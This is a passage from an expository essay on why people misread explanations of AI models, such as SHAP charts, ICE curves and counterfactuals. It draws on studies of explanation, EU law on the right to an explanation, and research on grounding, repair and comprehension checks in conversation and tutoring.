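If people go wrong because one chart lacks the answer, showing them the other charts might help. The interviewers next put all three of Alex's displays side by side on a dashboard and went through the four questions again. Together, the displays contained all the answers.

By then, most interviewees had a favourite chart and kept using it for everything. The person who had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves saw that the feature importance chart seemed to agree with their ranking, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Their flawed method had produced a correct ranking by luck, which made the misunderstanding worse. The person who had reasoned from the peak of the curve noticed that the counterfactual explanation didn't involve changing Alex's number of loans, and took that as confirmation. Another interviewee couldn't make sense of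 the bars and stopped looking at them.

The interviewees then tried a chatbot. A language model interpreted each question, chose a suitable explanation method and ran it on the network, so its answers came from real calculations. The chatbot was good at supplying missing information, but it never told people they might have misread the chart they started with. One interviewee studying Alex's feature importance chart received a ranking for the whole model, and found it "very confusing" that the two rankings differed. Another read about feature importance and still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual explanation must be the important ones. A third also read about feature importance but still questioned why ICE curves couldn't provide a ranking, and preferred to keep using them because they also showed the effects of changes.

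In each case the person received a correct answer and kept the faulty method. This is understandable, because a ranking of the inputs doesn't explain why a curve's steepness is a poor guide to that ranking. Similarly, education research on misconceptions has found that students often keep a mistaken belief when a text presents only the correct one, and change their minds more readily when the text also explains what is wrong with the old belief.

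The evidence against the chatbot is thin. All nine people used it last, after defending their interpretations aloud twice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Xuan and colleagues then left this version of the chatbot out of their online experiment because they considered the interviews sufficient. People who question a chatbot before settling on an interpretation might do better.

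### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding lower. They had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of its mechanism.

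In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. They showed people without technical training SHAP explanations of individual predictions and left them to form a picture of the whole model. The participants generalised from single cases to the entire model, and felt they understood it less well after the researchers examined their understanding. A chart of how each factor contributed to one applicant's prediction is easy to become familiar with, but it doesn't show how much of the model it leaves out.

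The illusion helps explain why over-interpretation goes unnoticed, but predicting which mistakes people will make requires knowing what the particular chart doesn't show. The illusion is also incomplete. In the 200-person study, people were slightly less confident about statements the explanation left open (67 out of 100 on average) than about those it settled (72), but their accuracy fell far more.

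### Does training help?

People who can build a model evidently can't always read an explanation of it correctly. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used interpretability tools, including SHAP, and reported in 2020 that many trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Xuan and colleagues also cite research by Dennis Collaris and colleagues in which data scientists' expectations of feature importance did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Neither study directly compared specialists with lay readers, so the findings don't show that specialists do as badly.

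In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed a row of numbers.

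The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each available move would bring. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant or which move each one belonged to. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed.

The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they thought it was more intelligent. Many wrote that they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, but they still wouldn't have known why it valued one move above another, which they would need to know to find a fault. The people without an AI background were impressed too, and one judged the robot intelligent because its output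 was incomprehensible.

Both groups read more into the numbers than was there. The students had recently taken exams on this kind of learning, so they had some relevant knowledge. Their training had also given them a habit of expecting numbers to be useful. Training may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because students at a research university differ from online workers in many other ways. The rankings also recorded only impressions, since nobody had to show that they understood any of the robots.

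The 200-person study did test understanding, but only seven participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, so it provides little evidence about experts. People who had studied or worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 2.74 out of 4 on the statements that the explanations settled, against 2.46 for everyone else. On the statements that the explanations left open, technical background made no significant difference, but general education made a small, significant one. Each step up a five-step scale, from leaving school early to a postgraduate degree, went with about 0.17 more correct answers out of four. Some other results are hard to explain. On the settled statements, people who were better at reading graphs did slightly worse, and among people with technical backgrounds, so did those with more education.

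Eidt and Feldhus (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. ELIA is a web application that shows the inner workings of a language model in charts, each with an explanation written by a second AI model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used it for about an hour and answered nine multiple-choice questions. The novices averaged 95%, those with intermediate experience 98% and the experts 100%. Experience did not correlate significantly with score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that ELIA had lowered the barriers for beginners.

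With 18 people, however, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might have made no difference or a very large one. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.30 less than a quarter of the time. A study would need about 85 participants to detect it four times out of five.

The questions were also too easy, a problem that more participants would not have solved. The average novice got less than half a question wrong, so the experts had almost no room to do better. No group saw the charts alone, so the study cannot show whether the written accounts helped. The students often asked the person running the session for context, which may also have helped them. All 18 were studying computer science, so even the novices were hardly lay readers. The study does show that such students can answer these particular questions after an hour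 with the system and someone to ask.

Training probably helps people understand what an explanation contains, but these studies give little reason to assume it also helps them notice what is missing. A convincing test would be to give data scientists and lay readers the same charts and include plenty of questions that the charts can't answer.

### Explanations that people feel they understand

Perhaps readers would need less training if a language model explained the chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven displays, which ranged from a plot of credit risk factors to a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Everyone rated each display twice, once on its own and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. The text explained what the display was for, how to read it and what it showed in this case.

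With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained most on both measures. The texts may have filled gaps in their knowledge or simply reassured them. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit either account, because they didn't test what anyone had understood.

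Some of the rise in felt understanding may be reassurance. Four of the seven displays explained a single prediction, and a heat map of one circuit board can't show how a model works in general. People who agree more strongly that they understand the model after reading about that heat map may be overgeneralizing, like the interviewees who applied Alex's curves to other applicants. The circuit board display produced the largest rise in felt understanding of all seven, but its text also included an earlier study's finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That finding is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heat map.

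Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both how people felt and how well they performed. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They then had to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question, regardless of which answer they thought was right. They did this first without an explanation, then with GPT-4's own account of its reasoning.

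| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

After people read the explanations, their confidence rose by more than a point, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 extra correct predictions in 700. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and practice could also explain it because the explanations always came second. Hong and Roth say the explanations helped people predict the model, which is true for some questions but overstates the overall result. The explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. When the new question changed an important condition, people were right less than half the time, both before and after reading the explanations.

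Some explanations misled participants. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

The researchers also tested language models as readers. Explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker model's by about 30, compared with two points for people. The models' yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, while guessing would match about half the time. A developer who tested explanations only on a language model would greatly overestimate how much they help human readers.

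### What European law requires

Misreadings of this kind matter in law because people in the European Union have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the agency had reached its result. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which EU data protection law entitles people to receive.

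The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, concisely and clearly enough for the customer to understand which data it used and how. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

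The evidence supports the court's view of formulas. In the 200-person study, people who could see the full model got half of the settled statements right. The models were also far simpler than those most credit agencies use.

The evidence for counterfactual explanations is more mixed. Only 53% of the same participants correctly judged the statement whose truth they could work out from the counterfactual explanation. All nine interviewees, however, could use Alex's counterfactual explanation to say what he should change. The interviewees had a chart instead of a sentence and more time to think, and some of the statements in the larger study contained a negative, which may have made them harder. A counterfactual explanation seems to be a reasonable way to tell people what would have led to a different decision, but it is a poor way to tell them what led to the actual one. Seven of the nine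 interviewees thought it also explained the actual decision.

The court said the person must be able to understand the explanation, but it didn't require companies to check whether anyone does. A company could ask its customers whether the explanation was clear, but the results from the volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers show that the customers' replies might be weak evidence that they understood it.

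The right to an explanation exists partly so that people can challenge a decision. Suppose Alex lived in Vienna and received only the counterfactual explanation about his payment rate. He might spend weeks disputing his payment record, even though he had lost the ten points because of a loan the company had wrongly listed under his name.

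## How do people check understanding in conversation?

If Alex had told someone at the finance company that he was about to dispute his payment record, his plan would have revealed his mistake, and that person could have saved him weeks by pointing to the loan. People in conversation constantly watch for signs of misunderstanding and deal with most of the problems they notice before they go on.

### Grounding

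In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process of checking understanding in conversation "grounding". It adds to the common ground, which is the knowledge that people in a conversation believe they share. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground*, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to be part of their common ground, each must expect the meeting, believe that the other expects it too, and believe that they both know this about each other.

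*Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes two sources of common ground. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community, so Alex and a loan officer can each assume the other knows what a late payment is. The rest comes from shared experience, such as looking at the same chart or having already discussed it.

In one experiment, a student on the Stanford campus showed people a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then the American president, beside his budget director, David Stockman. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". When the question was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20% answered "Stockman" and nobody answered "Reagan". Everyone else asked which man the student meant. The photograph was the same each time, so people must have used the wording to work out what the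 student assumed they knew.

Grounding has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker treats that evidence as sufficient. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". He said the whole question at the start, but succeeded in asking it only after she checked how it ended. Her "no" completes the acceptance phase because it answers the question he meant.

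A listener may fail to notice that someone has spoken, notice without catching the words, catch the words without understanding them, or understand. These failures need different remedies. Repeating a sentence helps someone who didn't hear it, but does little for someone who heard "negative contribution" and doesn't know what it means.

People in a conversation move on once they both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. If Alex only wants to know whether he got the higher limit, "you scored 31 and needed 50" is enough. If he is about to rearrange his finances, he and the loan officer need to be surer that he has understood. The two people may also set different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching a five-year-old boy a game. The boy thinks he has understood, but his father keeps testing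 him.

### What counts as evidence

Clark and Brennan argue that speakers want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just a lack of objections, because a listener who has misunderstood may see nothing to object to. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) lists five kinds of such evidence and ranks them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What Alex might do after hearing that late payments lowered his score |
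|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keep looking at the loan officer |
| A fitting next turn | Ask how long a late payment counts against him |
| Acknowledgement | Nod or say "mm-hm" |
| Demonstration | Say "So I'd have scored higher if I'd paid on time" |
| Display | Repeat "Late payments lowered my score" |

Clark and Schaefer's ranking doesn't suit explanations very well. They treat "mm-hm" as stronger evidence of understanding than a fitting next turn, but their own analysis suggests the reverse. Someone who says "mm-hm" only passes up the chance to ask for clarification. Someone who answers a question also passes up that chance, but shows that they recognised it as a question and what they took it to ask. Clark and Brennan call the fitting next turn "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence".

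Repeating the exact words, at the top of the ranking, has a similar problem. It is excellent evidence that the listener heard them, which is what matters with a telephone number. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. But Alex could repeat a sentence about his late payments without knowing what follows from it. For an explanation, a better ranking from weakest to strongest evidence would be attention and "mm-hm", then a fitting next turn, then a restatement in the listener's own words. In the terms of Buschmeier and colleagues, that ranking runs from claiming understanding to demonstrating it.

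If everything a person says needs evidence that it was understood, then a listener's "mm-hm" needs it too, and so does the reply to "mm-hm", without end. Clark and Schaefer avoid this problem by proposing that each piece of evidence needs only weaker evidence in return. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener moves the conversation on by saying "thanks very much". Traum suggests a simpler solution, in which words that only respond to an earlier remark need no acknowledgement.

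### Sharing the effort

Speakers seldom plan every sentence carefully, even though doing so could avoid some of the work of checking understanding. Clark and Brennan explain this with a principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to minimise their total work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. For example, saying "what's his name" and letting the listener supply the name can take less work than searching for it alone. An explainer in conversation can therefore begin with a rough attempt and improve the parts that cause trouble.

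The effort each technique takes depends on the medium. Two people talking face to face share their surroundings, see and hear each other, and can react while the other is still speaking, so a listener can say "okay" with almost no effort and without interrupting. Over a keyboard, the same "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt the other person's typing. A letter allows no immediate response, but the writer can revise it before sending it and the reader can reread it. Clark and Brennan predict that people will use the available techniques that take the least joint effort. Traum reports that how often people acknowledge each other does vary widely with the medium.

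### Repair

Repair is how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. McHoul compares it to returning a faulty drinking glass to a shop. Something goes wrong, someone points it out, and someone may then put it right. The person who points out the trouble need not be the one who fixes it.

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) made this distinction in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* after studying a large collection of recorded conversations. All four combinations occur in the recordings. The paper uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because there may be no mistake to correct, as when a speaker can't think of a name. In the table, "speaker" means the person whose words caused the trouble.

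| | Speaker completes the repair | Listener completes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker starts it | "this year I mean this quarter" | The speaker can't remember Watts's first name, and the listener says "Dan Watts" |
| Listener starts it | The speaker says that Al is here, the listener asks "He is?", and the speaker replies "Well he was" | The speaker says "playing around", and the listener says "fooling around" |

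Speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. Schegloff and colleagues attribute this mainly to the order in which each gets a chance to make the correction. The speaker can do it mid-sentence or in the short gap afterward. The listener has to wait for the next turn, and often waits a moment longer, which gives the speaker extra time. The speaker gets another chance after the listener replies.

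Even when listeners respond to a mistake, they usually only point it out and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, three children are playing water tag, and Steven has to count to ten. He counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan repeats "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" She evidently knows what should have come after six. Steven gets it wrong again, Nancy asks "Eleven?", and this time he gets it right.

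"Preference" in this theory refers to how conversation is arranged, not to what anyone wants. Another reason for the pattern is that a speaker who corrects a word on the spot saves the turns it would take someone else to query it. Schegloff and colleagues also note that anyone who understands a sentence well enough to correct it can usually just reply to it. They give no counts, so their work shows that the pattern exists but not how strong it is. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, looked for the same preference in the Lue, Yuan and Siamese dialects of Tai and found that repair worked the same way as in English.

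Learners may be an exception. Schegloff and colleagues had little data on this, but their impression was that adults correct children more freely than they correct each other, and they suggest that the same may apply to anyone who is not yet competent at something. If they are right, a loan officer can correct Alex's reading of a chart more directly than she could correct a colleague's slip of the tongue.

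### From "Huh?" to "You mean…?"

Listeners have several ways of starting a repair, and some locate the trouble more precisely than others.

| What the listener says | What the speaker learns |
|---|---|
| "Huh?" or "What?" | Something went wrong, perhaps with the whole sentence |
| "Who?", "Where?" or "When?" | The trouble concerns a person, a place or a time |
| "All the what?" | The listener missed the word after "all the" |
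| "One ten?" | The listener caught these words but has a problem with them |
| "You mean narrow?" | The listener has an interpretation and wants to check it |

Schegloff and colleagues found that people tend to move down this list. One listener began to repeat a word from the sentence "just til uh Monday", broke off, and instead asked whether the speaker meant a week from tomorrow. Another heard that someone's cousin taught "there" and asked "Where?". The speaker answered that it was Columbia, and he asked "Columbia?". She just said yes, so he asked "You mean Manhattan?". Only the last question revealed that he was thinking of Columbia University in New York, while she was thinking of a place called Columbia.

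The same pattern appears in languages other than English. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse and colleagues compared informal conversation in 12 languages from around the world. Listeners started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. In all 12 languages, they could make a general request like "Huh?", ask about one part of the sentence with a word like "Who?", or suggest an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. In each language, people tended to choose the most specific type they could. A specific request takes the listener more thought but saves the speaker from repeating or reworking everything.

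The more specific formats also give the explainer more information about what the explainee knows. If Alex looks at his chart and says "Huh?", the loan officer has to guess whether the bars, the baseline or the word "utilisation" confused him. If he asks "You mean I've borrowed too often?", she knows how he interpreted the chart.

### When the listener doesn't know there is a problem

Every format in the table requires the listener to have noticed a problem. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguish failing to understand from misunderstanding. A listener who fails to understand can ask for help, but one who misunderstands usually thinks they have understood, so the speaker has to spot the mistake.

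A speaker's best chance to notice a misunderstanding comes from the listener's reply. In a conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, a man asks "who evaluates the property", and a woman says the building society's surveyor does. Her answer makes sense, but it answers a different question from the one he meant. He says "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market", and she replies "whatever people will pay". Linguists call his correction a third-turn repair because it follows the question and the mistaken answer.

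A third-turn repair only works if the reply reveals the mistake, and many misunderstandings go unnoticed even between people. If the man had asked a yes-or-no question, she could have answered "yes" to a different question without either of them noticing. The interviewees who read Alex's negative bars as advice had misunderstood in this sense. A listener who knew how SHAP works could have corrected them, which the chart could not do.

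### What an explainer can do

An explainer can ask what someone already knows before explaining anything. The answer gives evidence about their common ground, so the explainer doesn't have to guess or wait for signs of trouble. Gilbert's explainer, who left out fact A because he wrongly believed the explainee knew it, could have avoided the mistake with one question.

Explaining in instalments keeps each piece small enough to check. Clark and Brennan quote an expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump. The expert mentions the spout, adds that it is "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", and waits for the novice's "okay" before saying where it goes. In another exchange, a caller starts to give his address as forty-nine Skipton Place. The person writing it down says "forty-one", and the caller corrects the number before giving the rest. The error would have been easier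 to miss if he had given everything at once. Speakers can also mark a phrase as doubtful by raising their pitch at the end of it, as in "the small blue cap we talked about before?", which invites the listener to confirm it before the speaker continues.

When the explainee has trouble with an instalment, the explainer can give an example or rephrase the instalment, as the man did when he replaced "evaluates" with "decides what price". An example can also test understanding if the explainee has to work out part of it.

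A comprehension check is any move an explainer makes to find out whether the explainee has understood. "Does that make sense?" takes the least effort but is the weakest check, because the explainee only has to claim understanding, and "yes" is the easy answer. A right answer to "What do you think would happen if you missed another payment?" is better evidence, because an explainee who hadn't understood could get it wrong. In teach-back, which doctors and nurses use with patients, the explainee restates the explanation in their own words. The explainee then has to demonstrate understanding, in Clark and Schaefer's sense, which takes more effort from both people than a nod. The grounding criterion suggests saving teach-back for occasions when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, such as explaining how to take a medicine.

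The philosopher Douglas Walton's theory of explanation includes a way to test understanding. He distinguishes an attempt to explain from a successful explanation, which must leave the explainee understanding something they didn't understand before. To check whether an explanation has succeeded, the explainer can question the explainee in what Walton calls an examination dialogue. His theory describes what a careful explainer should do, but most everyday explanations end without an examination.

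Madumal, Miller and colleagues analysed 398 explanation dialogues and built a model of the moves people make in them (*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). A dialogue opens with a question, which the explainer answers. The explainee may then accept the answer, ask a further question or dispute it. A dispute can grow into an argument within the explanation before the speakers return to the original question. The model allows for an explainee who disagrees as well as one who is confused. The explainer needs to tell disagreement from confusion, because rephrasing won't satisfy someone who understood the explanation and thinks it is wrong.

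### Alex talks to a loan officer

Suppose Alex takes his feature importance chart to Priya, a loan officer who knows how SHAP works. To find out what he already knows, she asks, "What have they told you about the score?" He tells her how the scale works and what score he needed. That is now common ground, so she doesn't need to explain it.

Priya presents a first instalment, "Each bar compares you with a typical applicant", and pauses. Alex acknowledges it with "mm-hm", so she presents the next: "The longest bar is your number of loans, and it's negative." Alex starts a repair by repeating the word that puzzles him, "Negative?", and Priya completes the repair by rephrasing: "It pulled your score down."

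"So I should take out more loans," says Alex. His reply is a fitting next turn, but it shows that he has misread the bar. Priya makes a third-turn repair: "No, I meant that the number you have now counted against you. The bar doesn't show whether more or fewer would be better." She points to his bars for on-time payments and credit used, which are both negative, though he would need to make more on-time payments and use less credit.

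Before going further, Priya asks a teach-back question, "How would you explain the loans bar to a friend?" Alex says, "My loans cost me points compared with most people, but I can't tell from this whether to get more or pay some off." He puts the point in his own words and includes what the chart can't tell him, which is strong evidence that he understands it. Priya accepts his explanation by moving on to the ICE curve for his loans, where he can look for an answer.

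Alex could easily have said "I see" and kept his conclusion about more loans to himself, and Priya would not have known to correct it. The teach-back would probably still have revealed the mistake, but asking "Does that make sense?" probably would not have.

### How pairs learn to understand each other

It is hard to judge from examples how much this joint work contributes, since a good explanation might have succeeded without it. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured how such work developed. Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made from the pieces of a Tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times each, with the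 same figures in a new order every time, and made mistakes on only 2% of the cards.

Most descriptions got shorter over the rounds. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round, the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a rising tone to ask for confirmation. By the sixth round, the description was "the ice skater".

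| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures settled by one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |

The matchers played a large part in settling on descriptions in the early rounds. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher replied with only a drawn-out "uh", so the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The matcher then said "okay". Once a pair had accepted a description, they could use it again without working it out again.

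Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs considered whether directors used fewer words only because fewer cards were left to choose from. In the first round, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position. If only the number of remaining cards mattered, they should have shortened as quickly in the sixth round, but they shortened by 0.4 words per position. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because sixth-round descriptions averaged eight words and could not have lost nearly five at every step.

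Practice alone might also have made the directors more concise. An earlier study by Krauss and Weinheimer provides better evidence against that explanation, because people who repeatedly described the same figure shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could speak in return. Clark and Krych (2004) describe speaking and listening as bilateral, meaning that both people shape what the speaker says.

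### Hearing every word is not enough

If a listener's responses shape an explanation, the result should suit that listener better than anyone else. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested this in 1989 with a similar matching task. While one person told another how to arrange a set of unfamiliar figures, an overhearer tried to arrange the same figures but could not speak. The overhearers heard every word but placed fewer figures correctly than the listeners who could reply. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count this result among the confirmed predictions of the collaborative theory.

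The theory attributes the difference to the matcher's ability to delay the conversation, which the overhearer lacked. A matcher who doesn't recognise the rabbit can say "uh" and get more detail. The director stops adding detail when the matcher is satisfied, whether or not the overhearer has found the right card. In later rounds, the pair may use a short name for a figure that the overhearer never identified.

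Overhearers may also have tried less hard, since nobody was waiting for their answer. People who take no part in such a conversation match fewer descriptions to the right figures than the person who helped choose the words, but they still do far better than chance, because a figure that looks like an ice skater to one pair often looks like one to other people too.

Recognising a figure is simpler than understanding why a network produced a score, and an explainee who has misread a chart may not know when to say "uh". Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that an explanation that worked for one person will work as well for the next. If the finance company taped Priya's conversation with Alex and played it to another applicant with the same record, that applicant would be an overhearer.

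## How well do those checks work between people?

Recordings of tutors and doctors show that few explainers do what Priya did with Alex and ask for a teach-back. Most ask whether the other person understands, or carry on without asking, and they tend to overestimate how much they have got across.

### What a "yes" is worth

Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, looked for signs that a tutor could use to tell what a student knows. Three graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on research methods topics that students usually find hard, such as graphs and statistical tests. The researchers transcribed 44 sessions of up to an hour each and compared what the students said with their exam scores and final course grades.

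Researchers rated each student's answer to a tutor's question. If the tutor asked what a t-test was, a complete answer would say that it shows whether the averages of two groups differ statistically. The answer "Ya know, two samples and all" was vague, and the answer that a t-test reveals an interaction was wrong.

They also counted replies to questions like "Do you understand?", which made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students said yes to 57% of these, said no to 7%, and didn't answer the rest. *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) reports that tutors asked 82% of the questions in these sessions. Students asked about 21 questions per session, so they must have heard "Do you understand?" or "Okay?" roughly 30 times an hour.

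The table shows how each habit correlated with achievement. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| What the student did more often | Exam score | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gave complete answers | 0.32 | 0.43* |
| Gave wrong or vague answers, or none | −0.52* | −0.49* |
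| Said they understood | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Said they didn't understand | 0.42* | 0.20 |
| Asked questions | −0.22 | −0.34 |

Saying yes had almost no connection with achievement, but students who said no tended to score higher on exams, probably because stronger students are better at noticing what they haven't understood. A tutor who took "no" as a sign of a weak student and "yes" as a sign of a strong one would therefore often be wrong.

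Person and colleagues call the quality of students' questions only a marginal guide to their understanding, because questions about reasons, causes or procedures were rare. These made up 22% of students' questions, or fewer than five a session, so a tutor would have little evidence to use. However, the share of such questions had a correlation of 0.44 with exam scores, higher than the 0.32 for complete answers.

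With so few students, the true correlation between saying yes and exam scores could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.45. The exams also covered the whole course, and only a tenth of the questions were on material from the tutoring sessions. The study therefore shows which habits are associated with being a good student, but not whether a student who said yes had understood the point in question.

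*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, a 2022 study, compares how often listeners think they have understood with how often they have. In the study, 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One person said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings by tone of voice, such as anger at someone who was half an hour late. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time but thought they had done so 85% of the time. When they thought they were right, they were right 46% of the time, only two percentage points more often than they were overall.

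The researchers chose phrases that were hard to interpret and didn't let listeners ask questions, so the 44% figure doesn't estimate how often people understand each other in daily life. But the result shows that an honest "yes" can be almost no evidence of understanding. Familiarity can make people more overconfident, as it does when they think they know how a zip works. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intention more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a Chinese language, which was nothing like their own.

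### How politeness hides confusion

A student who knows they are lost may still say yes when a tutor asks if they understand. Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995), in *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, explain this with the idea of face, the favourable image of themselves that people try to protect. Criticism and demands threaten face, especially between strangers of unequal power, as tutors and students often are. Saying "I don't understand" makes the student look slow and may imply that the tutor explained badly. A hard question from the tutor might embarrass the student. Both avoid embarrassment if the tutor asks an easy question and the student quickly says yes.

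In one transcript, a tutor asks how many F scores an experiment requires, and the student correctly says three. An F score helps researchers judge whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. The tutor asks what one of the three would show, and the student laughs and says "I'm not sure". When the tutor asks what an F score is, the student guesses "To see the size, uh, significance?" The tutor repeats the muddled phrase approvingly, rewords it, and supplies the rest of the answer. After a further explanation, the tutor asks "Do you see what I'm saying?" and the student replies "Um hmm".

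The student could say "three" without knowing what an F score was, and the tutor discovered this only by asking more questions. The student's "um hmm" at the end could mean that they understood or that they wanted to move on. The paper gives examples of how politeness can hide confusion but doesn't count how often this happens. Its comparison of two subjects suggests that politeness affects tutoring more in research methods than in algebra, where it is clearer whether an answer is right.

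### What tutors notice

When a student politely says "yes", a tutor might still be able to tell from the rest of the conversation what the student hasn't understood. Jeong, Siler and Chi tested this in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (1997). In their study, 11 undergraduates studying biology or nursing taught eighth graders, aged about 13, how blood circulates. Twice during each session, the student drew the path of the blood, and the tutor drew the path they thought the student believed it took.

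The researchers compared the drawings, and what people said about them, with a list of 38 correct facts. Students missed 46% of the facts. Tutors recognised 63% of those gaps, but only 7% of the wrong ideas that students expressed.

Jeong and colleagues also sorted the drawings into seven overall models of circulation. In the correct model, blood makes one loop through the lungs and another through the rest of the body, while some students imagined a single loop. Tutors identified the student's model 82% of the time when it was correct, 15% of the time when it wasn't, and 53% of the time overall. These percentages are consistent with 30 assessments, in which the student had the correct model 17 times and the tutors identified the student's model 16 times. A tutor who always assumed that the student had the correct model would therefore have done slightly better.

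Each tutor taught one student however they liked. With a second student, the tutor could only give prompts that encouraged the student to explain and contained no information about circulation.

| | Tutor taught freely | Tutor only prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised missing facts | 54% | 70% |
| Spotted wrong ideas | 0% | 13% |
| Assumed the student had the correct model | 100% | 65% |

Prompting may have helped because students reveal more of what they think when they explain than when they listen. But prompting always came second, so the tutors' practice may also have helped. Equipment failures left only five pairs in the first column and ten in the second. All the tutors were beginners, and even with prompting they missed 87% of the wrong ideas.

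### Why speakers think they have been clear

Explainers also tend to overestimate their own clarity. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had people read ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey a particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speaker turned away after each sentence, so as not to see the listener's reaction, and then judged whether the listener had understood. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, speakers in 40 pairs thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners had understood 61% of the time.

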